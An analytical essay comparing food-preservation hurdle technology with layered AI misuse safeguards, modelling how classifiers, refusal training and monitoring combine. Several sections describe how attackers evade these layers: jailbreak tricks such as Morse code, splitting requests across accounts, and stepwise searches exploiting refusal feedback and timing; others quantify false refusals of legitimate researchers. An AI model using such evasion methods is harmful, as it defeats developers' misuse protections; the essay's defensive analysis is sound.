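# Hurdle technology in food preservation as a model for layered safeguards against AI misuse

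## Preservation hurdles, AI misuse safeguards and the claim that weak barriers add up

Hurdle technology is a method of preserving food by combining several mild measures, none of which would keep the food safe alone. Food scientists use "hurdle" for anything that hinders the microbes in a food, such as acidity, salt, heat or chilling. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) protect their systems in what looks like much the same way, by stacking imperfect safeguards against people who want to use the systems for harm. Hurdles have a long record in food, but it is less obvious how much that record applies to AI safeguards.

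Makers of traditional salami never cook the meat, but a sequence of hurdles lets the sausage keep for a long time at room temperature. Salt and nitrite, mixed in at the start, hold back many of the bacteria already in the meat. Some bacteria grow anyway and use up the oxygen, which stops the species that need it and favours lactic acid bacteria. These multiply, crowd out competitors and make the sausage acidic. Over a long ripening, the nitrite runs out, the lactic acid bacteria dwindle and the acidity declines. But the sausage also dries throughout, which lowers its water activity (a measure from 0 to 1 of how much of a food's water is available to microbes), and in an old salami dryness is the main hurdle to spoilage.

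Sausage makers learned by trial and error to combine barriers against microbes, centuries before anyone had a theory of it. The theory came from Lothar Leistner of Germany's Federal Centre for Meat Research. In *Basic aspects of food preservation by hurdle technology*, Leistner (2000) dates the "hurdle effect" to a 1978 paper. The effect is that a food stays safe and stable if the microbes present at the start cannot get over all the hurdles. Hurdle technology followed in 1985 as a design method in which food scientists deliberately choose and combine hurdles. The usual ones are temperature, water activity, acidity, redox potential (roughly, how oxidising the food is), preservatives such as nitrite, and competing microbes. Leistner counts more than 60 possible hurdles.

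Hurdles are kept mild because a single severe measure, though often enough to preserve food, can make it unappealing. A fermented sausage needs enough acid to inhibit dangerous bacteria, but not so much that it tastes bad. Chilling extends the life of fruit and vegetables, but too much of it damages them. Many traditional foods that keep without a refrigerator rely on so much salt or sugar that consumers are moving away from them. Leistner advises strengthening each hurdle where it is too weak for safety, lowering it where it harms quality, and relying on the combination to preserve the food. Mild hurdles can be enough partly because the aim is usually to stop microbes from growing, which takes milder treatment than killing them all.

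Relying on a single hurdle is also fragile. In many refrigerated foods, cold is the main hurdle and sometimes the only one, so the food can lose all its protection if a delivery van warms up for an afternoon. A second hurdle would still provide some protection. Leistner suspected that several gentle hurdles might even work better than a single strong one if they disturb different parts of the microbial cell at the same time, and named this approach multitarget preservation.

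The method has a limit that matters for the comparison with AI. Food scientists choose a set of hurdles to control the number of microbes they normally expect. If poor hygiene leaves far more on the meat, the same hurdles may fail.

### The layers of an AI misuse stack

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. Several safeguards protecting the same system form a stack, and each one is a layer. Developers choose and arrange safeguards differently, but a typical stack has five layers, and a request passes through them in roughly the following order.

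Account checks happen before a user makes a request. The developer may verify a customer's identity, or open the riskiest capabilities only to vetted users such as biology laboratories. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that impostors can use stolen identities and that honest users with good reason to stay anonymous lose access.

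An input classifier then examines the request. A classifier is a model that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful, typically by estimating the probability that it is, and the developer sets how high that probability must be before the system blocks the request. People can get past an input classifier by splitting a harmful task into steps that each look innocent, or by spreading the steps over several accounts.

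If the request gets through, it reaches the main model, which has its own safeguard because it has been trained to refuse harmful requests. Developers show the model examples of such refusals and reward it for answers that human raters approve. This training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A jailbreak is an input that exploits this remaining knowledge to get help the safeguards should have blocked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, lists tricks such as writing the request in Morse code or in a language that was rare in the training data. Many leading models now resist most of the tricks on its list, but people keep finding new ones.

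The output classifier checks the answer, so it can catch a harmful reply to a request that looked harmless. It can also catch some jailbreaks, because disguising the question does not necessarily disguise the answer. Checking text before the user sees it causes a delay.

The last layer is monitoring, which covers patterns of use over time. A person who asks forty slightly different questions about the same toxin may never trigger a classifier, but someone reviewing the account can see the pattern, and the developer can ban the account. Monitoring often comes too late to recall an answer, but it can limit how many attempts a person gets.

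Real products combine these layers. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 had refusal training, real-time classifiers and account-level enforcement against biological and chemical misuse. These layers depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, so the comparison with food applies to hosted systems. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can download them, run the model without classifiers or account checks, and retrain it until it no longer refuses.

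Too strict a safeguard can make an AI assistant useless, just as too severe a preservation hurdle can make a sausage inedible. If a developer lowers the score at which a classifier blocks a request, the system will stop more harmful requests but also produce more false refusals, which are blocks on legitimate requests. The problem is worst where honest and dangerous work overlap. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack, for example, may want to know similar things about a virus. The Frontier Model Forum warns that filters may block legitimate scientific queries at a high rate. Nobody would pay for a model that refused everything, even though it would be perfectly safe, so developers, like sausage makers, have a reason to prefer several moderate barriers to one severe one.

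Every customer tastes the same salt in a preserved food, but false refusals fall mostly on people whose work resembles misuse. A developer who looks only at average satisfaction could miss them.

### Two claims in one

The case for layering contains two claims that are often conflated. The first is that barriers that are inadequate individually can be adequate in combination. The second is that the combination remains adequate when the opponent adapts. A set of safeguards can stop nearly every harmful request in a fixed collection and still fail against one patient person who studies it for a week.

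An adaptive attacker changes the attempt in response to the defence. Even a refusal helps, because it shows that the wording failed. The attacker can then rephrase, split the question or open a new account. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that refusing malicious requests outright may push the people behind them to vary their methods, which makes the misuse harder to see.

Microbes seem to be much easier opponents than people, because a bacterium does not know what killed its neighbour. If microbes do not adapt to several barriers at once, food preservation can only inform the claim that weak barriers add up, and not how well barriers hold against people who adapt. Whether microbes adapt in this way needs testing. Leistner already noted that bacteria under one stress can become more tolerant of others, an effect microbiologists call cross-protection, and bacterial populations also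 evolve. The food record is more useful to AI developers than it first appears if combined hurdles hold even when microbes adapt to them, but less useful if they hold only because adaptation is rare.

### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

AI developers usually base their case for layered safeguards on "defence in depth", a principle best known from nuclear power, rather than on food preservation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes it as a series of consecutive and independent levels of protection, all of which would have to fail before people or the environment came to harm. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* uses the same reasoning and credits aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles.

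The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model illustrates the claim that weak barriers add up. Each barrier is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. The diagram is very popular. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a study of how health professionals understand the metaphor, quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum on a conference where six speakers in a row showed it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) apply the model to AI in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, with a caption saying that current techniques all have flaws but that layering them can protect much better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the everyday example of vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together cut infections a good deal although none of them works every time.

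If three layers each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. *CivicShield* (2026) uses this reasoning to justify its design for protecting government chatbots with seven layers from different fields. The security chapter in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same argument, but complains that everyone recommends layers without working out how much protection each one adds.

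The argument is weakest in assuming that the misses are unrelated. In Reason's model the holes open and close at random, which suits hospital errors. Someone attacking an AI system, however, deliberately looks for the place where the holes line up, and several layers may well have the same hole, for instance if developers trained them on similar examples. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes shared failures its central question. It still favours defence in depth over relying on one extremely dependable technique, on the ground that no technique is dependable enough.

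Practitioners can miscount their layers of defence. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) describes some who instruct a model to behave, train it to behave better, and believe that they now have defence in depth. The paper compares this to a doughnut, a single slice with one big hole, because the extra training makes the hole smaller but doesn't add a second layer.

Nuclear power is an awkward model for other reasons too. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) starts from it and lists the differences. Reactors are hardware, so engineers can install a spare pump, whereas a spare copy of a classifier would make the same mistakes as the original. Reactors also fail in a fairly limited number of ways, while AI systems vary in design and can fail in many ways, whose probabilities are harder to estimate.

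Food preservation avoids some of these difficulties. Its barriers are deliberately weak, because strong ones ruin the product, and they hold back living microbes. The comparison with AI safeguards seems to be new, as a brief search found no published work that develops it. The case for it therefore has to rest on the evidence rather than on earlier authority.

### What each kind of evidence can show

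Mathematics can show when weak barriers must add up to a strong one and when they need not, but finding out whether salt and acid, or two particular classifiers, meet the conditions requires measurement.

In food, it is fairly easy to test whether combined hurdles do more than single ones. A laboratory adds a known number of bacteria to a food, applies the hurdles one at a time and then together, and counts the survivors. Microbiologists often report the result as a log reduction, where each log is a tenfold fall in the number of living microbes, so a 5-log reduction leaves 1 in 100,000. Experimenters learn little about adaptation from a short test on one strain, though. To study it, they have to expose microbes to one stress before another, or grow them under stress for many generations.

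Outbreak investigations examine real factories and kitchens. They can show how a protected food made people ill, including whether the hurdles failed even though they were applied as designed or someone left one out. They cannot provide a failure rate because nobody investigates the food that caused no illness.

The basic measure for AI stacks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attacker obtains a harmful answer. Researchers can test whether the layers fail independently, as the arithmetic requires, by running a fixed set of requests through each layer separately and checking whether the layers miss the same ones. But a fixed set does not change when requests are blocked, so testing the claim about adaptation takes people or programs that keep attacking the whole stack and learn from each failure.

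The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such results can depend on who the testers are, how many rounds they get and what access they have, and that a team finding nothing does not show that the risk is low. Because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers do, Shah and colleagues recommend handicapping the defence by telling the testers exactly how the safeguards work or by loosening the thresholds. A stack that survives this has passed a harder test than most outsiders could set. If the testers do break it, the stack might still have stopped an outsider without those advantages, so the report of a break should state what help they had.

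The record of deployed systems should in principle count for most, because they face real opponents and stakes, but that record is patchy. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and the cases they can report are largely the ones they caught. A person who talks a chatbot into giving dangerous help has every reason to keep quiet, whereas at least some victims of food poisoning see a doctor, who may order a test and alert the health authorities.

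## Theory: when several weak barriers make a strong one

Barriers can combine in at least three ways. Hurdles such as chilling slow the growth of microbes, treatments such as heating kill them, and AI safeguards block some requests and let others through. Calculating the combined effect involves multiplication in all three cases, which makes them look more alike than they are.

### Slowing growth

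Microbiologists who predict how fast bacteria will grow in a food often use the gamma model. They give each hurdle a factor between 0 and 1, written γ, which is the share of the best possible growth rate that would remain if that hurdle were the only one. Then they multiply:

growth rate = optimum rate × γ(temperature) × γ(acidity) × γ(water activity) × ...

Suppose chilling and acid would each halve the growth rate on their own, and salt, by lowering the water activity, would cut it to 40% of normal. Together they would leave 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%, of normal growth, far less than any one of them would alone.

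Bacteria growing at a tenth of their normal speed can still reach large numbers, because growth compounds. If they normally double every hour, they double 24 times in a day, and one cell becomes about 17 million. At a tenth of that speed, they double 2.4 times in a day, and one cell becomes about five. But after ten days, the slower population has also doubled 24 times. The hurdles have delayed this growth by nine days, which is enough for a sandwich but not for a salami that has to keep for months.

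The gamma model also predicts that growth stops only where one of the hurdles would stop it alone, however many others are present, because a product of numbers above zero is never zero. Tack, Nimmegeers and colleagues (2018), in *A low-complexity metabolic network model for the respiratory and fermentative metabolism*, cite experiments that contradict this. Heat, acidity and weak acids such as acetic acid each narrow the range of the others in which bacteria can grow, so bacteria that are already too warm stop growing at a milder acidity than they otherwise would.

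Modellers therefore multiply by one more number, an interaction term written ξ (xi), which also runs from 0 to 1 and can bring growth all the way to zero. The usual recipe comes from work on the bacterium *Listeria* by Le Marc and colleagues. It starts by scoring each hurdle from 0, for no hindrance, to 1, for a level that would stop growth alone. If d is that score, the scores combine into a single number, ψ (psi):

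ψ = the sum, over all hurdles, of d ÷ (2 × the product of (1 − d) for the other hurdles)

Nanje Gowda, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Model for Listeria monocytogenes in RTE Meats*, explain how ψ determines ξ. Up to a ψ of 0.5, the hurdles do not interact and ξ is 1. Between 0.5 and 1, ξ equals 2(1 − ψ), and at 1 or above there is no growth. Two hurdles that each score 0.3 give a ψ of 0.43, so the plain gamma model applies. At 0.4 each, ψ is 0.67 and the interaction removes a further third of the growth. At 0.5 each, ψ reaches 1 and nothing grows, although neither hurdle would stop growth alone.

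Maktabdar, Wemmenhove and colleagues (2025), in *Development of extensive growth and growth boundary models*, built a model of this kind for *Bacillus cereus*, a cause of food poisoning, with 11 factors found in dairy products. It predicts how acidic a food must be to stop the bacterium growing, measured as pH, where a lower number means more acid and each whole step is a factor of ten. In a salted white cheese at 25°C, growth stops at pH 4.76, almost exactly where acid alone would stop it. Cream cheese has less salt but also contains acetic, citric and lactic acids, and its limit is pH 5.04. In a processed cheese with more of those acids and a phosphate salt, the limit is pH 5.67. The processed cheese can therefore be about eight times less acidic than the white one and still prevent growth.

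The recipe fixes ξ in advance rather than fitting it to the bacteria in these cheeses, so its credibility depends on whether the predictions are accurate. *New Term to Quantify the Effect of Temperature on pHmin-Values* (Martinez-Rios, Gkogka and Dalgaard, 2019) compared a *Listeria* model that uses the same recipe with 1,129 observations, mostly from foods. The model correctly predicted whether the bacteria would grow in 90.3% of cases. In 4.4%, it predicted no growth but the bacteria grew, which is the dangerous kind of error. Some of this error is hard to avoid, because the growth limit is a zone in which the outcome is uncertain, and its position varies between strains. For chilled foods that must keep for more than five weeks, the paper cites advice to aim for a ψ above 2, well clear of the zone.

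The worked example is a cream cheese at pH 5.2. In a refrigerator at 5°C its ψ is 2.1, and *Listeria* cannot grow. At 25°C the other hurdles on its label are not enough. Its ψ is 0.4, and *Listeria* grows from one cell per gram past the critical level of 100 in two and a half days. A recipe with somewhat more acid has a ψ of 2.4 even at 25°C, so it does not depend on refrigeration.

### Killing

A step that kills removes a fraction of whatever is there, so log reductions add:

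log(survivors) = log(starting number) − (log reduction of step 1 + log reduction of step 2)

If a food contains a million microbial cells, a 2-log step leaves 10,000 and a second leaves 100. If it starts with 100 million, the same two steps leave 10,000, so killing steps can also fail when meat is heavily contaminated.

Adding the logs assumes that the second step kills the same share of the survivors as it would have killed of the original population. The actual share can be higher or lower. Suppose one cell in a thousand tolerates both steps. Of the million, about 100 ordinary cells survive as before, but so do all 1,000 tolerant ones, so the combined reduction is about 3 logs instead of 4. A third step of the same kind would barely change the total reduction.

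On the other hand, the first step may leave survivors weakened. Atasoy, Bartkova and colleagues (2024), in *Methods for studying microbial acid stress responses*, describe cells that survive a stress but are injured, and that grow late or not at all unless they can recover. A second step that reaches them in this state may kill a larger share of them than it would of healthy cells. Experimenters can also mistake an injured cell for a dead one if it forms no visible colony in time.

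The log reduction from a treatment also depends on the growth phase of the bacteria. Atasoy and colleagues note that *Listeria* resists acid best when the population has stopped growing and worst in the middle of rapid growth, so an experimenter who tests only fast-growing cells will overestimate the acid's effect.

### Filtering

An AI safeguard that works as a filter either blocks a harmful request or misses it. If two layers independently miss shares p1 and p2 of harmful requests, the share that passes both is p1 × p2. For ten techniques that each fail one time in ten, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* puts the chance that all ten fail together at one in ten billion. Such figures need correcting when the failures are not independent, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* acknowledges.

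For two layers the correction is exact. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give it as an identity:

share that passes both = p1p2 + ρ√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

Here ρ is the failure correlation, more commonly called φ when outcomes are yes-or-no. It measures how much two layers fail on the same cases. It is 0 if they fail independently and rises to 1 if they always fail together.

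If each layer misses 10%, the square root comes to 9%. Two independent layers then jointly miss 1%. With a φ of 0.4 they miss 1% + 0.4 × 9%, or 4.6%, and with a φ of 1 they miss 10%, so the second layer adds nothing. At 0.4 the second layer is still worth having, since it catches 54% of what the first one missed, but a developer who simply multiplied the two miss rates would have expected it to catch 90%.

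φ is easy to misread when the layers differ in strength. Suppose one layer misses 10% of requests and the other 1%, and every request that gets past the stronger layer also gets past the weaker one. The weaker layer then adds nothing, yet φ is only about 0.3, because it cannot reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal.

Layers with different designs can still fail together because some requests are harder to catch than others. Suppose 90% of requests are easy and each layer misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each layer misses 55% of them. Each layer then misses 10% of all requests, so multiplying the two rates predicts that both layers will miss 1%. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, they jointly miss 3.25% of all requests, more than three times the prediction, and nearly all of these are hard requests.

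Decades ago, software engineers hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail on different inputs, so that when one failed, the others could still give the right answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. It also cites a recent experiment in which twelve AI models wrote the programs. Taking a majority vote among five versions improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the versions had failed independently.

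*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) mentions reliability engineers' standard tool for dealing with shared causes, the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause common to all the components. If each layer misses 10% of requests and a tenth of those misses have a common cause, then 1% of requests pass every layer. Adding layers cannot push the total below 1%, so neither ten layers nor fifty can achieve the one-in-ten-billion figure.

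All of these calculations take the mix of requests as given, but an attacker picks the requests. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a failure correlation therefore holds only for the kind of attack used to measure it. (For real safeguards even the correlation on a fixed set is difficult to measure.)

### Refusing honest users

False refusals accumulate too, since one layer is enough to block a request. If the layers err independently and their false-refusal rates are f1, f2 and so on, then

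share of honest requests refused = 1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2)...

If their errors are independent, five layers that each wrongly block 2% of honest requests together block 9.6%. Correlation helps here, because the layers then block more of the same requests. Two layers that each block 10% of honest requests together block 19% if their errors are independent, but only 15.4% if the correlation between their errors is 0.4. A layer that works differently from the others may therefore catch attacks they miss, but also block honest requests they would have allowed.

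Alotaibi and Ahmed ran this comparison on a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected open model. They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, so the refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the prompts were refused with at least one of them. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been 81%, so the safeguards tended to refuse the same prompts. But when all seven ran together, the stack refused 83%.

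The extra refusals included 23 prompts that were answered when only one safeguard was in place, whichever one it was. Two of the seven safeguards do more than block or pass prompts. One adds an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and the other runs several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the answers. Each changes the text that the rest of the system processes. The formulas above assume that every layer judges the same text, which may not be true when the layers run together.

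### A weakened cell and an intact request

In food, all the hurdles act on the same cells. A cell has to keep its internal conditions stable, which biologists call homeostasis, and this costs energy. It has to cope with acid that leaks in, replace damaged proteins and adjust to salt. Tack and colleagues based their model of *Escherichia coli* on this cost:

growth rate = (nutrient uptake − upkeep) × yield

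In the model, a cell under favorable conditions needs only about 4% of the glucose it can absorb for upkeep. Acidity increases this need, each weak acid adds its own amount, and temperatures above 37°C increase it steeply. Growth stops when upkeep takes all the glucose the cell can absorb.

A simple example is a cell with 100 units of spare energy. Coping with acidity at 60% of the level that would stop growth takes 60 units, so the cell grows at 40% of its normal rate. A preservative at 60% of its own limit would also take 60. The cell can grow under either stress alone, but not under both, because together they require 120 units. The gamma model without ξ would have predicted 16% of normal growth (0.4 × 0.4). The full model is more complicated, partly because cells exposed to weak acids also take up more glucose. If the stress continues until a cell has used up its reserves trying to restore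 homeostasis, the cell may die, which Leistner called metabolic exhaustion.

This is a plausible explanation for ξ, but Tack and colleagues assumed that the demands on the cell simply add and did not test this for each combination. Their model also doesn't go below 21°C, because they found no data on how cold changes a cell's upkeep. It therefore leaves out refrigeration, which much of food safety depends on.

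A request to an AI system has no energy to lose, so if the input classifier lets it through, the model receives it exactly as the attacker wrote it. It is no easier for the next layer to catch, and probably harder. In the example with a φ of 0.4, the second layer misses 10% of all harmful requests but 46% of those that got past the first, because the first layer has already removed many of the easy ones. Killing steps also select their survivors, as the tolerant cells showed, but unlike a plain filter, they can injure them too. Only experiments can show whether selection or injury has the larger effect in a given food.

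Developers can reproduce the cell's situation by adding up suspicion scores across layers. Suppose each layer scores a request separately and blocks it at 10 points. A request that scores 6 at the input classifier and 6 at the output classifier passes both. If the layers shared a running total, it would reach 12 and the system would block the request. The scores add up as the cell's 60 and 60 do, so the system catches requests that are somewhat suspicious in several ways. The total could also run across a conversation or the life of an account. A vaccine researcher would accumulate points too, so the developer has to set the limit with such people in mind.

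An attacker's losses can carry forward too. If a blocked attempt means losing an account, forfeiting a payment or waiting a day, each layer sets the attacker back even though the prompt's wording is unchanged. The wording can also become harder to get right, because the same text has to pass every layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the example of a filter that looks for unnatural strings of characters. An attacker can pass it by writing fluent sentences, but fluency doesn't help against a classifier that judges meaning. In principle, then, far fewer prompts may pass a whole stack than attacks on each layer alone would suggest, although the stacks Alotaibi and Ahmed tested were mostly weaker than such attacks would suggest.

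### What an attacker gains by searching

So far we have assumed that an attacker makes each request only once. But attackers can try again, and their chance of success then depends mainly on how much they can keep from a failed attempt.

If three independent layers each admit 10% of attempts, a blind attacker, who varies everything at random and learns nothing from failure, has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, chance of success per attempt. Success therefore takes 1,000 attempts on average. A stepwise attacker, who can solve the layers one at a time, varies one part of the attempt until it passes the first layer, keeps that part, and starts on the second. Each layer takes about ten tries, so three layers take about 30. Adding a fourth layer would raise the average to 10,000 attempts for the blind attacker, but only to about 40 for the stepwise attacker.

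Both figures assume that each new try has an independent 10% chance of beating a layer, that the attacker can recognise success, and that nobody changes the layers or cuts off access. The figure of 30 also assumes that the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt, and that a part that beats one layer keeps working while the attacker changes the other parts. This last assumption is doubtful for a single piece of text, because changing it to beat one layer can spoil the disguise that fooled another. Most real attackers probably fall somewhere between the two figures.

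Correlated failures help even the blind attacker. If two layers each admit 10% of attempts and fail independently, an attacker needs 100 tries on average to pass both. If their failures are correlated with a φ of 0.4, 4.6% of attempts pass both layers and the average falls to about 22 tries, barely more than the 20 that a stepwise attacker needs. A developer who builds the layers from the same training data may therefore gain very little by hiding which layer blocked a request.

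Bacteria also search for a way past the hurdles, though not deliberately. Suppose one cell in a million tolerates a certain acidity and, independently, one in a million tolerates a certain level of salt. Among 100 million cells, about 100 tolerate the acid, but the chance that any cell tolerates both is one in 10,000. If the two hurdles act at once, almost certainly no cell survives. If the acid comes first and the survivors have time to grow back to 100 million, about 100 of the new cells will tolerate the salt too. Regrowth helps the bacteria as saved progress helps the attacker. Cross-protection would invalidate the calculation, because cells that tolerate the acid would then be more likely to tolerate the salt.

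For AI developers, the gap between 1,000 and 30 tries shows how much feedback helps an attacker. If the system revealed all three layers' verdicts after every try, an attacker could work on all three at once and would need only about 18. Using the same refusal for every layer hides some of this information, but timing may still reveal it, since an instant refusal points to the input classifier and one that cuts off a half-written answer points to the output classifier. Vague refusals also leave honest users unsure what they did wrong.

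A limit on attempts does more, if it is low enough. The table shows the chance of getting past all three layers before reaching the limit, under the assumptions above.

| Attempts allowed | Blind attacker | Stepwise attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 2% | 32% |
| 100 | 10% | 99.8% |

With five attempts, the two attackers are almost equally harmless, because the stepwise one has too few tries to use what the failures reveal. With a hundred, the stack barely slows the stepwise attacker. A limit on attempts has to cover all of a person's accounts, because someone who opens twenty accounts with five attempts each has a hundred attempts and remembers what they learned from the earlier ones. Account checks may therefore prevent more misuse than just the requests they stop directly. A daily limit is weaker than a total limit because it only delays the attacker, just as slowing microbial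 growth to a tenth of its normal rate only postpones spoilage.

False refusals restrict how low the limit on blocks can go. If five layers together wrongly block 9.6% of honest requests, a user who sends 100 such requests will be blocked about ten times. A rule that closes an account after five blocks would shut out most of these users.

Adding a weaker but different layer can also protect better than adding a stronger, similar one. Suppose the first layer misses 10% of harmful requests. If the second also misses 10%, and its failures correlate with those of the first at 0.4, the pair misses 4.6%. A second layer that misses 40% looks much worse when tested alone, but if its failures are independent of the first layer's, the pair misses only 4%. Negative correlation would be better still. If two layers each missed 10% of the requests in a test set, but never the same ones, together they would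 miss none of them.

Against a stepwise attacker, the developer needs layers that conflict, so that beating one makes another harder to beat. If the layers are merely different, the attacker can still beat them one at a time, even if they fail independently. For example, an attacker who disguises a request to fool the input classifier may also have to ask for a disguised answer to fool the output classifier. The model may then make mistakes in disguising the answer, or a classifier may flag the disguise.

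## Laboratory experiments on combined hurdles in food

After a single mild stress, a bacterium usually restores its homeostasis and starts growing, but later than it otherwise would. Under several stresses at once, the repairs may require more energy than it has, in which case it does not grow.

Leistner reports that in some foods the bacteria that could not grow also disappeared. He suggests that they died of metabolic exhaustion after using up their reserves on failed repairs. He called this "autosterilization" because the food becomes safer the longer it is stored.

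### Bacteria that die in storage

The earliest evidence came in 1970 from an experiment on liver sausage. Leistner and a colleague varied the sausage's water activity with salt and fat, contaminated it with *Clostridium sporogenes*, a relative of the bacterium that causes botulism, and heated it to 95°C at the core. *C. sporogenes* forms spores, dormant cells that can survive such mild heating. They then kept the sausages at 37°C, and the surviving spores disappeared in those whose recipe prevented growth.

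This seems odd, because a dormant spore uses hardly any energy and should be able to survive. Leistner's most likely explanation is that spores can germinate in conditions too harsh for the resulting cells to multiply. A spore that germinates in such a sausage loses its protection and becomes an ordinary cell that cannot grow.

Leistner's laboratory also contaminated Chinese dried meats with salmonellae, staphylococci and yeasts. The microbes died quickly without refrigeration, especially in meat that was barely too dry for them to grow. If dryness killed them by directly damaging their cells, they should have died fastest in the driest meat, so this result favours metabolic exhaustion as the explanation. The evidence is not conclusive, because drying also slows the chemical reactions that damage cells.

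Researchers at Unilever's laboratories in Vlaardingen tested the idea in margarine-like emulsions contaminated with *Listeria innocua*, a mostly harmless relative of the dangerous *Listeria monocytogenes*. The bacteria disappeared faster at 25°C than at 7°C, faster at pH 4.25 than at pH 6.0, faster without oxygen than with it, and faster when the water droplets in the fat were small. The researchers concluded that more hurdles exhaust the bacteria faster, probably because they raise the energy a cell needs.

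Leistner's account of these emulsions relies partly on a personal communication and gives no cell counts or measurements of the cells' energy, so their exhaustion is only inferred from how fast they died. Acid damage, like most chemical processes, is also faster at higher temperatures, which could explain the temperature result without any failed repairs.

Whatever the mechanism, chilling can help bacteria survive longer in a food where they cannot grow. Cold slows their metabolism. Leistner notes that salmonellae survive longer in refrigerated fermented sausages and mayonnaise than in those kept at room temperature, and may last long enough to make someone ill. But if the other hurdles are too weak to prevent growth by themselves, refrigeration is needed to keep the food safe, because at room temperature the bacteria have enough energy to maintain themselves and still multiply.

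Manufacturers do not always know whether their products are stable without refrigeration. *Further Developments in the Utilization of Hurdle Technology for Food Preservation* (Leistner, 1994) describes how the German Army wanted fresh-tasting meat rations that would keep for at least six days at 30°C. In response, 24 companies named 100 of their products that they considered stable without refrigeration. Leistner's laboratory incubated the products and could confirm this for only 75.

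### Several small hurdles or one large one

Leistner argued for multitarget preservation on the grounds that repairing damage strains a microbial cell. If one hurdle makes the cell's membrane leak while another blocks an enzyme, the cell needs two kinds of repair at once, so small amounts of several preservatives might work better than a larger amount of one. Doctors already treat tuberculosis with combinations of drugs, and Leistner hoped that food scientists could learn to choose hurdles by target in the same way.

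In support, Leistner cites an experiment by Hammer and Wirth on additives that all lower the water activity of meat products. The additives' effects only added up, as expected if they share a target. The experiment does not show that additives with different targets do better.

Leistner's laboratory tested combined hurdles on paneer, an Indian fresh cheese, prepared with tomato, onion and spices. It normally spoils within two days in the Indian heat. When the laboratory canned it at pH 5.0 with a water activity of 0.97 and a mild heat treatment, it kept for several weeks. A slightly drier version, with a water activity of 0.96, also kept with half the heat. Slightly drier paneer evidently can be heated much less, which helps preserve its taste. This does not establish that the hurdles strengthen one another, since independent effects could produce the same trade-off.

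Whether several small hurdles beat one large one depends heavily on how each hurdle's effect changes with its dose. Suppose one dose of a preservative leaves bacteria growing at 50% of their normal rate, and a double dose leaves them at 40%. Replacing the extra dose with a different preservative that also halves growth would leave 25%, even if the two act independently. But if a single dose of either preservative leaves 90% and a double dose of one leaves 40%, combining single doses of both would leave 81%, much worse than the double dose. The combination would then work better only if the two preservatives strongly reinforced each other.

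Maktabdar, Houmann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and validation of extensive growth and growth boundary models*, calculate how long cold-tolerant *Bacillus cereus* in cottage cheese would take to grow from 10 cells per gram to a critical 1,000. They predict 18 days at 8°C and eight days at 10°C. Adding 54 parts per million of sorbic acid, a common preservative, to the cheese's water would extend the time at 10°C to 25 days. That is less than a fifth of the amount of sorbic acid that would stop growth by itself at the same acidity. The prediction supports Leistner's practical advice to use small amounts, but a preservative that has most of its effect at low doses could produce the same result without any synergy.

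### Synergy or independent effects

Synergy means that a combination does more than its parts would if they acted independently. It is easy to see synergy where there is none. For example, if one dose of a preservative leaves 90% of growth, two independent doses should leave 81%, so if a double dose leaves 40%, the preservative counts as synergistic with itself. Lambert, Johnston and colleagues make this argument with a mathematical model in *Theory of antimicrobial combinations*. They show that apparent synergy in a standard killing test can result from combining substances whose effect is not proportional to their dose.

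Lambert and Bidlas (2007), in *A study of the Gamma hypothesis*, looked for interactions between hurdles in *Enterobacter sakazakii*, an opportunistic pathogen. They varied acidity, salt, temperature and six weak acids, including acetic and lactic acid, and tested some of the combinations. Acidity and salt showed no sign of interacting, and temperatures between 25°C and 41°C did not change the relative effect of mixtures of acetate and acidity. They concluded that such hurdles do not interact synergistically, and that food companies could run fewer tests by multiplying known single effects to predict growth, as in the gamma model.

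Their work also helps explain why weak acids so often seem to act synergistically with low pH. A weak acid such as acetic acid inhibits bacteria mainly in its intact form, and lowering the food's pH turns more of the acid into that form, so the same amount of vinegar is more potent in a more acidic food. This happens in the food's water, before the acid reaches any cell, and a model that includes only the intact form of the acid accounts for it without an interaction term.

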